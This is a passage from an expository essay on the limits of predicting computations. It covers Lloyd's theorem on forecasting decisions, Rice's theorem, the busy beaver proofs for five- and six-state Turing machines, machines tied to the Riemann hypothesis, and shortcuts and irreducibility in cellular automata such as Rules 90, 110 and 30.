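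The argument also works only if the decision maker already has the shortcut. Finding it may take more steps than it saves. Suppose that a decision takes a billion steps, that searching the source code takes five billion, and that the search turns up a shortcut of a thousand steps. For one decision due at noon, the search takes five times as many steps as deciding directly. It saves steps overall only once there are six or more decisions of the same kind. Lloyd's theorem also applies to the search, because a program that could, within the limit, find and use a shortcut for every decision maker would be the method M that can't exist.

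For a forecast to replace the run, it must also be exact, and the answer must be all that anyone wants from the run. A forecast that the bid will be above 50 can't replace working out the bid. If an auditing program reads 10,000 invoices before it approves a budget, and it approves every year, a forecast of "approve" is correct and takes little compute, but it leaves the invoices unchecked.

Some tasks have no fastest program, so we cannot always save the slogan by applying it only to the fastest program for each task, which by definition has no steps to skip. Manuel Blum's 1967 speedup theorem shows that for some computable functions, every program has an equivalent that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs.

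### A second party with more computing power

Lloyd's theorem compares the number of steps a forecaster and a decision maker take, but it doesn't limit how quickly the forecaster takes them. Scott Aaronson (2013) makes this objection using Alice, who wants to predict Bob. She needs only somewhat more computing power than he has, because the time hierarchy theorem is close to tight, and simulating a program can take little more computation than running it. By the figures above, Bob makes a million-step decision in a millisecond, and Alice needs a computer a little more than 20 times as fast to know his answer first. If she has a replica of Bob's program that runs directly on her machine, a computer twice as fast is enough.

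Bob could make Alice's forecast wrong if he knew it, so Aaronson has her seal it in an envelope that is opened after Bob acts. Alice can also use cryptography instead of an envelope. She joins her forecast to a long random string, scrambles the two with a function that nobody can feasibly reverse, and publishes the result. After Bob acts, she reveals the forecast and the string, and anyone can scramble them again to check that the result matches. Without the random string, Bob could scramble "yes" and "no", the only two possible forecasts, and see which one Alice had published.

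Lloyd accepts that a neuroscientist monitoring someone's brain could correctly predict their decision before they make it, but he writes that the decision remains open to that person. His account of free will requires only that people can't predict their own decisions before making them.

Krumm and Müller doubt that the speed of a prediction has much to do with free will. In their example, scientists scan the flat of a cook called John Smith in the evening and lock the scan and a powerful computer in a safe. The computer simulates his night and works out which of thousands of breakfasts he will make. If it finishes before breakfast, the scientists can show John the forecast straight after he chooses. If it finishes later, they open the safe at the laboratory and show him that the result depended only on the previous evening's scan. Krumm and Müller argue that any conclusion about John's freedom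 should be the same in both cases. They think the important question is whether the simulation had to contain a counterpart of John's thoughts, such as his memories of his late wife. Their argument doesn't affect Lloyd's theorem, but it does weaken his use of it.

### Forecasts that reach the person forecast

Much of the older debate concerns announced forecasts. Donald MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, imagines a "super-observer" with complete knowledge of a person's brain and unlimited powers of calculation, who tries to predict whether that person will have porridge or prunes for breakfast. If the person reads the forecast, their brain changes, but the forecast was based on the brain as it was before. Revising the forecast to allow for that change also changes the effect of reading it, which leads to the regress that Popper had described. MacKay concludes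 that no forecast of a voluntary action can be offered to the person without risk of contradiction. A forecast of a sneeze already under way avoids this problem because hearing it does not affect the sneeze.

MacKay's argument applies even if forecasts are instant and take no computation. It is also compatible with determinism, and MacKay agrees that the observer could predict the breakfast accurately by keeping the forecast secret.

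A careful reader might not fully accept the argument, because the regress often stops. With two options, the observer can work out what the person would do after hearing each forecast, and there are only four possible patterns of response.

| After hearing "porridge", the person eats | After hearing "prunes", the person eats | Forecast the observer can safely announce |
|---|---|---|
| porridge | porridge | "porridge" |
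| prunes | prunes | "prunes" |
| porridge | prunes | either |
| prunes | porridge | none |

Somebody who can't stand prunes is in the first row, and the observer can tell them "porridge" and be right, so that forecast is a fixed point. Only the contrary person in the last row makes every announcement false. MacKay could answer that people in the first row could still defy the forecast, even if they never do. He also points out that in the third row, where either announcement would come true, the listener isn't obliged to believe either one, because the other would have been just as correct. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, MacKay (1970) holds that such claims can differ in truth-value for the agent and for onlookers.

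Even a simple machine can defy a prediction. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that receives a forecast of whether it will flash its red or green light, then flashes the other one. The forecast will be wrong even if the forecaster has complete information about the past and unlimited time and computing power, because the box acts after receiving it. G, from Lloyd's proof, also does the opposite of what is forecast, but unlike the box, it has to compute the forecast itself, so it can run out of time. An onlooker who sees the box receive the forecast "green" can easily predict that it will flash red.

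Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, write out the contrary program in symbols. Let A(p; i) be a forecast of what program p outputs on input i, either 0 or 1. The program R takes a program's number p and does the opposite of what A forecasts for p on its own number:

$$R(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A(p;p) = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } A(p;p) = 1 \end{cases}$$

Giving R its own number as input leads to the same contradiction as in G's case, so an A that never gives a wrong answer must run forever on this question. R is G without the deadline, and removing the deadline turns a late forecast into one that never comes. Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth go on to argue that free will involves something uncomputable that lies outside physics. R does not support that, since it is a short, ordinary program built on top of A. Anyone who follows the argument can also forecast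 that R, given its own number, will wait for A forever and never answer.

A program that forecasts its own decision is in the position of MacKay's listener, because the forecast and the decision are in the same memory. The forecast still can't change the decision if the part of the program that decides never reads the cells that hold the forecast. This protects the forecast's accuracy, but it means the program can't use the forecast to decide.

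### Lunch at Josie's

Lloyd himself may provide the best counterexample to his slogan. In a passage from *Programming the Universe* (2006), which he reprints as an appendix, he recalls years of lunches with his wife at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same small plate of chile rellenos every time, as his wife had known all along he would.

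She predicted his choice with almost no effort by assuming that the pattern in her record of his earlier lunches would continue, without simulating his deliberation. This contradicts the claim that predicting a decision always takes at least as much effort as making it. It doesn't conflict with the theorem, because her method isn't general and would have failed on the day he tried something new.

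Lloyd had the same record, since he had been at every lunch. He could have predicted his order before opening the menu, then ordered it without reading the menu at all. Using the forecast as his decision would have saved him a long study of the menu on every day he ended up ordering the rellenos. But reading the menu is also how he would have found out about a new dish he preferred, which a forecast based on past lunches would have missed.

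## Five-state Turing machines: reading a program without running it

Lloyd's wife forecast his lunch from a record of earlier lunches, with no access to how he chose. Someone who has a program's text can instead try to work out from the instructions what the program will do, without running it in full. Programmers call this static analysis. Compilers do it when they warn that a program uses a variable before giving it a value. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that limits every method of this kind. Turing machines with five internal states show how much people can find out within that limit, and how much work it takes.

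### Rice's theorem

A semantic property of a program depends only on what the program does, so two programs with the same behaviour either both have it or both lack it. Outputting X at some point is a semantic property, but having more than a hundred lines is not. According to Rice's theorem, if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no program can take the text of any program, always finish, and correctly output whether that program has the property.

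Take the question "will this program ever output X?" and suppose that a program V always answers it correctly. Then V would also solve the halting problem. For any program P, we can write a new program P′ with two instructions:

1. Run P with its output switched off.
2. Output X.

P′ reaches its second instruction only if P stops, so it outputs X exactly when P stops. V's answer about P′ would therefore show whether P stops, and no program can determine that for every P.

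The same argument works for any other semantic property. Suppose a program that loops forever in silence lacks the property. (If it has the property, we can test for the opposite property instead, since a test for one is a test for the other.) Pick some program Q that has the property, and change the second instruction of P′ to "do what Q does". If P stops, P′ behaves exactly like Q and has the property. If P never stops, P′ behaves exactly like the silent loop and lacks it. So a test for the property would again be a test for halting.

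According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), Turing proved a closely related result in 1936: no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. The same note points out that halting is easier to verify than non-halting, because a machine that halts has a finite run anyone can check, while the claim that a machine never halts covers infinitely many steps. Almost all the hard work on small Turing machines has gone into proving that they never halt.

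### What the theorem leaves open

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always correctly decide a nontrivial question about behaviour for every program. Analysis can still work if it is limited to questions about the code itself, covers only some programs, or sometimes gives no answer, but each of these restrictions limits what we can learn.

A program can count the rules in a table or search for a particular instruction in one quick pass. This usually reveals little about behaviour, since many different texts behave alike. But a Turing machine with a rule in every cell of its table can never stop, and this is clear from the table alone.

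The analyser can also answer questions with a step limit by simulating the program up to the limit, as with Lloyd's decision makers. The simulation is slower than the run, and a "no" answer does not show what happens after the limit.

An analyser that may answer "unknown" can always finish and never be wrong, for example by answering "unknown" every time. Better analysers settle more programs, but each must leave infinitely many unsettled. If one left only finitely many, adding a stored list of the right answers for those would produce a method that settles every program, which can't exist.

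Restricted languages are the most drastic option. Suppose a language allows a loop only if the number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. Every program in it stops, so the halting problem disappears. But such a language can't express its own interpreter. If it could, there would be a program I(p, x) that gives the output of program p on input x, and from it one could write

$$D(p) = I(p, p) + 1.$$

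Given its own text as input, D would have to output its own output plus one, which is impossible for a program that always stops. So a program in this language can contain its own source code but not a general interpreter to run it. Some questions remain hard despite the restriction. A program that runs machine M for n steps and outputs X if M has stopped needs only a counted loop, so deciding whether some input n makes it output X is still the halting problem.

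Some restrictions apply to the machine instead. In a reversible Turing machine, no two configurations (tape, head position and internal state taken together) lead to the same next configuration. *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (2026) proves that one procedure settles halting for every reversible machine with two internal states, from any finite starting tape. None of these machines is therefore universal, because halting is undecidable for a universal machine.

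Asking vaguer questions about a program does not, in general, avoid Rice's theorem. Abstraction replaces exact states with coarser classes of states, for example by recording only whether a number is positive. *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2021) extends the theorem to a class of coarse descriptions of programs, including some that the original doesn't cover, such as how fast a program's running time grows. Any property of such a description that some programs have and others lack is undecidable, and any computable test that accepts every program with the property must also wrongly accept infinitely many without it. An analyser can still compute some safe coarse description of every program, but it can't always find the most accurate one.

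### The longest run that ends

The results above concern infinitely many programs, but even tiny programs can be hard to predict. A Turing machine with five states and two symbols has a table of only ten cells.

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó, looking for simple examples of functions that no program can compute, invented the busy beaver game. Some machines with n internal states eventually stop when started on a tape full of 0s, and others run forever. S(n) is the number of steps taken by the longest-running machine that stops. Anyone who knew S(n) could tell whether any n-state machine stops on such a tape by running it for S(n) steps. If it were still running after that, it would never stop. So no program can compute S(n) for every n, though people can still work out particular values. S(2) is 6, S(3) is 21 and S(4) is 107.

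S(5) is 47,176,870. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, describe how an online collaboration proved this in 2024. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the winning machine in 1989. Here it is in full, with "1RB" short for "write 1, go right, state B":

| Internal state | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
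| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | no rule (stop) | 0LA |

At a billion steps per second, this machine finishes in about a twentieth of a second. The hard part was showing that no other five-state machine runs longer and then stops. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove this.

Each of the ten cells can hold one of 20 rules (two symbols, two directions, five next states) or none, which makes $21^{10}$ tables, about 16.7 trillion. Most are redundant. The project started from an empty table, ran the machine, and filled in a cell only when the machine reached it. If the first rule is "write 0, go right, stay in state A", the machine moves right forever and never uses the other nine cells, so one argument covers about 794 billion tables. The project also skipped mirror images and tables that differ only in their state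 names. This left 181,385,789 machines. Nobody could know this number in advance, because finding the next cell to fill in requires first determining whether the machine stops.

### The pipeline

A decider, in this field, is a program that reads a Turing machine and answers "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". Computability theorists use the word for programs that always give a definite answer. The project applied a series of deciders to each machine until one answered "halts" or "never halts". The table simplifies the order slightly, since some deciders ran more than once with different settings.

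| Method | Never halts | Halts | Share of all machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop detection | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 | 96.69% |
| Groups of neighbouring cells (n-grams) | 6,005,142 | 0 | 3.31% |
| Repeated blocks | 6,577 | 0 | 0.004% |
| Finite automata | 23 | 0 | below 0.001% |
| Weighted automata | 17 | 0 | below 0.001% |
| Simulation up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 | below 0.001% |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 | below 0.001% |
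| Reuse of another machine's proof | 24 | 0 | below 0.001% |
| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 | 100% |

The loop detector is barely static analysis, because it runs the machine for a limited number of steps and checks the history of internal states, symbols read and head positions. If the machine returns exactly to an earlier configuration, it will repeat the steps in between forever. More often, the machine repeats a pattern that moves along the tape onto fresh blank squares, and then it will also never stop. A limit of 130 steps was enough to settle almost 97 percent of all the machines.

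Running a small machine briefly and then reasoning about what happened is usually enough to tell whether it will halt. Sometimes the reasoning can also work backwards from the halt. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a machine whose first 10,000 steps look extremely complicated. It can halt only by reading a 0 in state C, and tracing back three steps from that moment shows that no earlier configuration could have led there. The machine could therefore halt only within its first few steps, and it didn't. The final proof did not need this method, but the example shows that one can sometimes predict a machine's behaviour even when the run gives no hint of it.

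### Closed sets of configurations

The other deciders in the table all use abstraction, with the exception of the simulator. The general method, abstract interpretation, consists in carrying out a program's instructions on coarse classes of states instead of exact ones. The project's version goes by the name "closed tape language". To prove that a machine never stops, find a set of configurations that meets three conditions:

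1. It contains the starting configuration.
2. It is closed under the rules, so one step from any member leads to another member.
3. It contains no configuration in which the machine stops.

A machine that starts inside such a set can't leave it or halt inside it. The set may include configurations the machine never visits, as long as none of them is a halting one.

Here is a machine small enough to do by hand.

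| Internal state | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go left, state B | keep 1, go right, state A |
| B | write 1, go right, state C | keep 1, go left, state B |
| C | no rule (stop) | keep 1, go right, state A |

The machine goes back and forth over a block of 1s and adds a 1 at each end. No configuration ever occurs twice, so looking for an exact repeat can't prove that it runs forever. It would stop if it ever read a 0 in state C. To show that this can't happen, we can sort the configurations into five classes. In all of them, the tape holds a single unbroken block of 1s, with 0s everywhere else. The blank starting tape counts as a block of length zero, with the head just to the right of it.

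| Class | What one step can lead to |
|---|---|
| State A, head on a 1 | state A on a 1, or state A just right of the block |
| State A, head just right of the block | state B on a 1, or state B just left of the block |
| State B, head on a 1 | state B on a 1, or state B just left of the block |
| State B, head just left of the block | state C on a 1 |
| State C, head on a 1 | state A on a 1, or state A just right of the block |

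The machine starts in the second class, and every entry in the right-hand column is one of the five classes, so it never leaves them. In all five, state C occurs only with the head on a 1, so the machine never stops. Five short checks establish this without running the machine. But the "or"s in the classes leave out the length of the block, so the classes can't be used to predict when the machine will turn around or what the tape will hold after a million steps.

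Coarser classes would fail. If we kept only the internal state and the symbol under the head, then after a step from state B on a 0 we would no longer know what the next square holds, and we'd have to allow for state C on a 0. That configuration never occurs, but we couldn't rule it out, so we would have to answer "unknown".

A suitable set exists for every machine that never stops, since the configurations the machine visits meet all three conditions. The difficulty is describing such a set in a way that a program can check. The deciders in the table describe their sets in different ways.

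The n-gram method proved that over six million machines never stop. It records only the internal state, the symbol under the head and the n squares on either side. In Blanchard and colleagues' example, n = 3 and the machine is in state B on a 0, with 011 to the left and 100 to the right. The rule is "write 1, go right, state C". After this step, the squares to the left are 111, the head is on a 1, and to the right are two 0s and an unrecorded square. The method fills in that square using the groups of three it has already recorded on the right-hand side. If these include both 000 and 001, it follows both possibilities. It continues until no new combinations turn up, which proves that the machine never stops, or until it reaches a combination with no rule, in which case the answer is "unknown". There are only finitely many combinations, so the method always finishes. For the three-state machine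 above, one square on each side is enough, because the square to the right of the head always holds a 1 in state B.

The repeated-block method replaces a run of identical blocks with "at least n copies". For each of the 6,577 machines the method handled, the project searched for a block length and a threshold n that worked, and stored them in the proof.

In both automata methods, finding a set of tapes and checking it are separate steps. A finite automaton is a simple program that reads a string of symbols once, with a fixed number of memory states, and accepts or rejects it. This lets a small table describe an infinite set of tapes. Weighted automata also keep a running total, so they can recognise, for example, a row of 0s followed by exactly as many 1s, which ordinary ones can't. The project's proof includes 40 automata as certificates. Finding some of the ordinary ones took weeks of nearly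 brute-force search, but checking one takes very little computation.

### Thirteen machines that needed their own proofs

No decider could settle thirteen of the machines, so people had to prove individually that each one never stops. Most are named Skelet, after the nickname of Georgi Georgiev, whose program left 43 five-state machines unsettled in 2003.

Skelet #1 eventually settles into a moving loop, the kind that the loop detector finds in millions of other machines. But it starts looping only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and each turn of the loop takes more than eight billion steps. At a billion steps per second, the machine would need about 10³⁵ years to reach the loop. Another of the thirteen, Skelet #10, works as a pair of counters that use Fibonacci numbers instead of powers of two. Skelet #17 has a table with only ten cells, but its computer-checked proof is almost 7,000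 lines long.

A contributor known as mxdys combined the deciders, the enumeration and the individual proofs into a single proof in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Checking it now takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. According to *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's AI model Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof for all but two machines into Lean, another proof checker. The last two followed within two weeks.

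Blanchard and colleagues call it surprising and lucky that no harder cases turned up among the five-state machines. A short table can encode a famous open problem. For instance, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a 25-state machine can check the even numbers one by one and stop if it finds an exception. Nobody could have ruled out beforehand that one of the 181 million machines did something similar by accident.

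### Six states and Antihydra

With six states, this does happen. In June 2024 mxdys picked out a machine that people now call Antihydra, and another contributor, Racheline, showed that its fate depends on a simple question of arithmetic. Its twelve-cell table comes down to this:

```
x = 8
balance = 0
while balance >= 0:
    if x % 2 == 0:
        balance = balance + 2
    else:
        balance = balance - 1
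    x = x + x // 2
```

The program repeatedly adds half of x to x, rounding down, and keeps a score that rises by two when x is even and falls by one when x is odd. Antihydra stops if and only if this loop ends, which requires more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones at some point. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and the score after those eight numbers is 10.

If odd and even numbers came up like heads and tails, the balance would rise by half a point per round on average, and the chance that it would ever fall one below its present level would be about 0.618. Simulations have already taken the balance past a billion, so on this assumption the chance that it ever drops below zero is $0.618^{1{,}073{,}720{,}885}$, or about 1 in $10^{224{,}394{,}394}$. Researchers describe such machines with John Conway's joke word "probviously", from "probabilistic" and "obvious".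 This estimate isn't a proof, because the numbers follow a fixed rule and are not random. Blanchard and colleagues note that, under similar models, some machines that provably never halt would be expected to halt. The rule also resembles the Collatz problem, a notoriously hard question about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. Conway proved in 1972 that no procedure can settle every question in a broad family of Collatz-like problems.

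The short program is an exact shortcut for Antihydra. One pass through its loop replaces many steps on the tape, 47 in the first round and ever more later on, so simulating the machine takes far less computation. But the faster simulation doesn't settle whether the run ever ends.

Six-state machines that stop can be just as unmanageable. The longest known run takes more steps than a tower of 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. That run is too long for anyone ever to simulate step by step, so its discoverers had to deduce that it ends.

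The lists that BusyBeaverWiki, the project's wiki, keeps of unsettled six-state machines show how quickly the rest are giving way.

| Date | Unsettled six-state machines |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | 1,458,704 |
| 13 May 2024 | 35,788 |
| 28 November 2025 | 1,416 |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,094 |
| 31 August 2026 | 999 |
| 30 September 2026 | 797 |
| 30 October 2026 | 608 |

The recent lists count machines as one if their fates are known to be linked. Counted separately, 1,303 machines were left on 30 October. The drop in 2024 came from running the five-state deciders on the six-state machines. Much of the recent speed comes from AI. BusyBeaverWiki's September bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), lists the growing use of AI solvers as a large factor in that month's rise, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports much more AI assistance than in the five-state project, especially for the last thousand machines.

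*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google DeepMind that looks for compact rules like Antihydra's. It simulates a machine and compresses the tape into blocks of repeated symbols. A language model then guesses rules for how the blocks change, tests them on further simulations, and writes an informal proof, which an AI agent turns into a formal one in Lean. The system found and proved exact rules for eleven six-state machines with no documented analysis. All eleven remain unsettled, because the rules turn the question of whether each machine halts into an arithmetic question without answering it. The method starts from a record of the run rather than from the machine's table, so its guesses can be wrong, but Lean checks that the rules hold at every step.

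Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). They present this as continuing a tradition, since Brady made the same prediction about S(5).

### A machine that tested the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, was for a long time the most famous open problem in mathematics. In May 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published a Turing machine that stops if and only if the hypothesis is false. Their paper, *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), uses an equivalent statement that needs only whole numbers and fractions. For every n from 1 upwards,

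$$\left(\sum_{k \le \delta(n)} \frac{1}{k} - \frac{n^2}{2}\right)^2 < 36n^3,$$

where δ(n) is a whole number that one gets by multiplying certain primes together. The machine tests n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at the first n for which the inequality fails. It has 5,372 states. Later that month Yuri Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and Aaronson reached 744, as Aaronson announced in *Three announcements*. By October 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids*, Google DeepMind had a version with 95.

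For ten years, anyone could read the 744-state machine's full table of 1,488 cells and see exactly what it would do at each step, but they could not tell whether it would ever stop. Running it would have settled the question only if the Riemann hypothesis was false. A closed set of configurations could have shown that the machine never stops, but proving that the set contained no halting configuration would have meant proving the hypothesis.

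Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released that proof on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude, and it runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof are correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports separate checks, including one with an independently written checker that went through 1,484,729 declarations without an error. So the machine never stops, and neither do its smaller successors.

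Some mathematicians are unhappy with the proof. Maksym Radziwill of New York University told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that mathematics is really about the question "why?", which 17 million lines of code don't answer. This hardly matters for a forecast, because somebody who only wants to know whether the machine stops needs a correct answer and a reason to trust it, and the proof provides both.

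An earlier, smaller case dates from 1965, when James Randels described how to build a machine of fewer than 400 states that would stop only if Fermat's Last Theorem was false. About thirty years later, Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem showed that the machine would never stop. In both cases the answer came from number theory rather than from studying the machine's table.

A particular set of axioms may also be too weak to prove that a machine runs forever. In October 2026, Vladimir Reshetnikov built a 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and stops if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this without assuming something stronger than ZFC.

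### Reading one's own table

A program that has its own source code is in the same position as these researchers. It can run a loop detector on its table, look for a closed set of configurations or search for a proof. A decider's answer depends only on the table, so it is the same whether the program or someone else runs the decider. If determining whether the program halts requires solving an open problem, the program has to solve that problem too.

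A program that analyses itself faces an added difficulty. A five-state machine is too small to contain a decider. The Coq proof of S(5) is 27,274 lines long, not counting the imported proofs for most of the thirteen difficult machines. Any program that contained this much machinery would be far larger than any machine the project settled, and it would have to analyse that machinery along with the rest of its code. Its analysis would also be part of its own run, so to determine whether it stops, it would have to determine whether the analysis stops.

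bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a machine, built with the recursion theorem, that searches all the proofs in some theory for a proof that the machine itself never stops, and stops if it finds one. Suppose the theory proves only true statements. If the machine found such a proof, it would stop, and the theory would have proved something false. So the machine never finds one and never stops. An outsider who trusts the theory can work this out in a few lines, but the machine's search will never find a proof of it.

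The program's author can do better by making the program easy to analyse. An author who uses only counted loops, whose limits are known in advance, can often prove before the program runs that it will stop within, say, a million steps. The author can store that figure in the program, which can then look up a correct upper limit on its own running time in one step. Like the five classes for the three-state machine, the figure is a coarse forecast that doesn't include the program's output.

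## Cellular automata: exact forecasts and coarse ones

A programmer can sometimes give a program a coarse forecast of itself that takes little compute, such as an upper limit on its running time. Cellular automata are useful for studying how often such forecasts exist, because their source code is tiny and researchers have searched whole families of them. The simplest kind is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At each step, all the cells update at once, and a cell's new value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours.

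Three cells can hold eight combinations, so a table with eight entries is the complete rule. There are 256 such tables, so the source code of each "elementary" automaton fits in a single byte. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who began studying these automata systematically in the early 1980s, numbered them by reading each table's eight entries as a binary number.

| Left, centre and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
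|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell, Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New centre cell, Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two rules differ in only three entries, but one has a drastic shortcut and the other probably doesn't.

### Seven passes instead of a million

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if the sum of its two neighbours is odd and 0 if it is even. Each number in Pascal's triangle is also the sum of the two above it. So if the automaton starts from a single 1, its row n is row n of Pascal's triangle with 1 for every odd number, 0 for every even number, and an extra 0 in each gap. For example, row 5 of the triangle is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, which becomes 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and filling the gaps gives 10100000101. A standard formula gives the numbers in the triangle directly, so we can find row 5 without computing rows 1 to 4.

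A similar shortcut works for any starting row. After two steps, a cell is the sum of the cells two places to its left and right, because its own old value enters the sum twice and cancels out. By the same argument, it depends only on the cells four places away after four steps, eight places away after eight steps, and so on for each power of two. One million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven passes over the row give the same result as a million steps.

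Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) note in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that simulating Rule 90 from a single 1 takes about n² cell updates to reach row n, because each row is wider than the last. Computing row n directly takes time proportional to n, which is about the time needed to write it down.

### Rule 110

Under Rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Matthew Cook proved that this rule can carry out any computation. His *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) gives a procedure that turns any Turing machine and its tape into a starting row, with a central pattern between two others that repeat forever to the left and right. Cook first assumed that Rule 110 would need exponentially more steps than the machine it simulates, but Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that polynomially many are enough.

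So no program can always tell whether a given pattern will ever appear in a Rule 110 run, since that would solve the halting problem. Running the automaton for n steps always gives the value of a particular cell at step n, but universality rules out a general shortcut as good as Rule 90's. When Rule 90 starts with a single 1, the work of finding one cell grows only with the number of digits in n. A method that did this for Rule 110 on every starting row would also give the results of long Turing machine computations almost at once, contradicting the time hierarchy theorem.

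That leaves a lot of room for smaller savings. Nobody has found a large one, but some authors write as if none could exist. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes from Rule 110's universality that one must simulate each step in sequence, "without shortcuts". It also cites results that, for many automata, prediction is P-complete, meaning that every problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated into it. P-completeness concerns only enormous speed-ups from running many processors in parallel, and it rules those out only if some polynomial-time problems can't be sped up that much.

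Predicting a cellular automaton can be P-complete even when there is a much faster method than running it. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes automata designed to take n² steps, or n³ or more, to imitate n steps of a Turing machine. Predicting them is still P-complete, but anyone who recognises the imitated machine in the starting row can run it directly and skip most of the automaton's steps.

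Having a shortcut for each part of a system doesn't guarantee a shortcut for the whole. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, emulates Rule 110 by alternating three rules along the row, each trivial on its own.

### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram called a system "computationally irreducible" if the only way to find its state after n steps is to go through all the earlier steps. In the 1980s he conjectured that most automata with complicated behaviour are like this. Zwirn and Delahaye find the idea appealing but not robust. For example, running Rule 124, which is Rule 110 with left and right swapped, and reversing the final row gives the right answer without passing through any of Rule 110's own rows. Taken literally, the definition would therefore make Rule 110 reducible, even though this method saves no computation.

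A definition of irreducibility based only on speed would leave out the requirement that any method of getting the result go through the same steps as the original process. A program can compute the factorial of n, for example, without computing the smaller factorials, because it can multiply the numbers from 1 to n in any order.

Zwirn and Delahaye define computational irreducibility using Turing machines that take a number n and output row n of the automaton. One machine has to work for every n, since for any single n a program could print a stored row.

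1. An enumerating machine writes rows 1, 2, 3 and so on, in order, on its way to row n.
2. An approximation of an enumerating machine may write a stand-in for each row instead, provided that one fixed program can turn every stand-in into the true row with little extra work. "Little" means a vanishing share of the average time per row in the fastest enumeration.
3. An automaton is computationally irreducible if every machine that outputs row n for every n is such an approximation.

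From this they prove that no machine can compute row n of an irreducible automaton faster than the fastest enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. By definition, any machine that outputs the rows writes stand-ins along the way. Adding the program that converts each stand-in into the true row produces an enumerating machine. The n conversions take a negligible share of the fastest enumeration's time, so the original machine can't be much faster than that enumeration.

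The limit on extra work is very tight for elementary automata. The average time per row is about n steps, and reversing a row of 2n + 1 cells takes at least that long, so running Rule 124 and reversing its rows would not count as an approximation. In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) allows a fixed multiple of the average instead, and the theorem still holds.

The theorem is conditional, and nobody has shown that its condition holds in any particular case. In 2023 Zwirn wrote that a proof for Rule 110 was out of reach, and that even the existence of an irreducible function was an open problem. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) doesn't change this, because its proof that irreducible systems are unpredictable only restates the definition.

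Rule 30 is the other famous candidate. When it starts from a single 1, its centre column looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $10,000 for an answer to each of three questions about the column, and noted that it does not start repeating in the first billion steps. One question is whether computing the nth cell takes effort at least proportional to n. *Rule 30*, a page on the amateur mathematics site Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, still listed all three as open in October 2026. Parts of the pattern are easy to forecast, because every diagonal parallel to the right-hand edge repeats. But the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows, and the edge moves further from the centre column with every step.

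### Forecasting blocks instead of cells

All of this concerns exact forecasts. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether one can do better by giving up detail. The method in their 2004 paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, is to cut the row into blocks of N cells and replace each block by one symbol, using a table P, the projection. They then look for a rule g for the symbols such that

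$$P(f^N(x)) = g(P(x))$$

for every row x, where f is the original rule and $f^N$ means N steps of it. If this holds, running the automaton and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and running g. It is a form of abstraction, like the classes of configurations that prove that a Turing machine never stops, but here the coarse description has to evolve by an exact rule of its own, with no "or"s.

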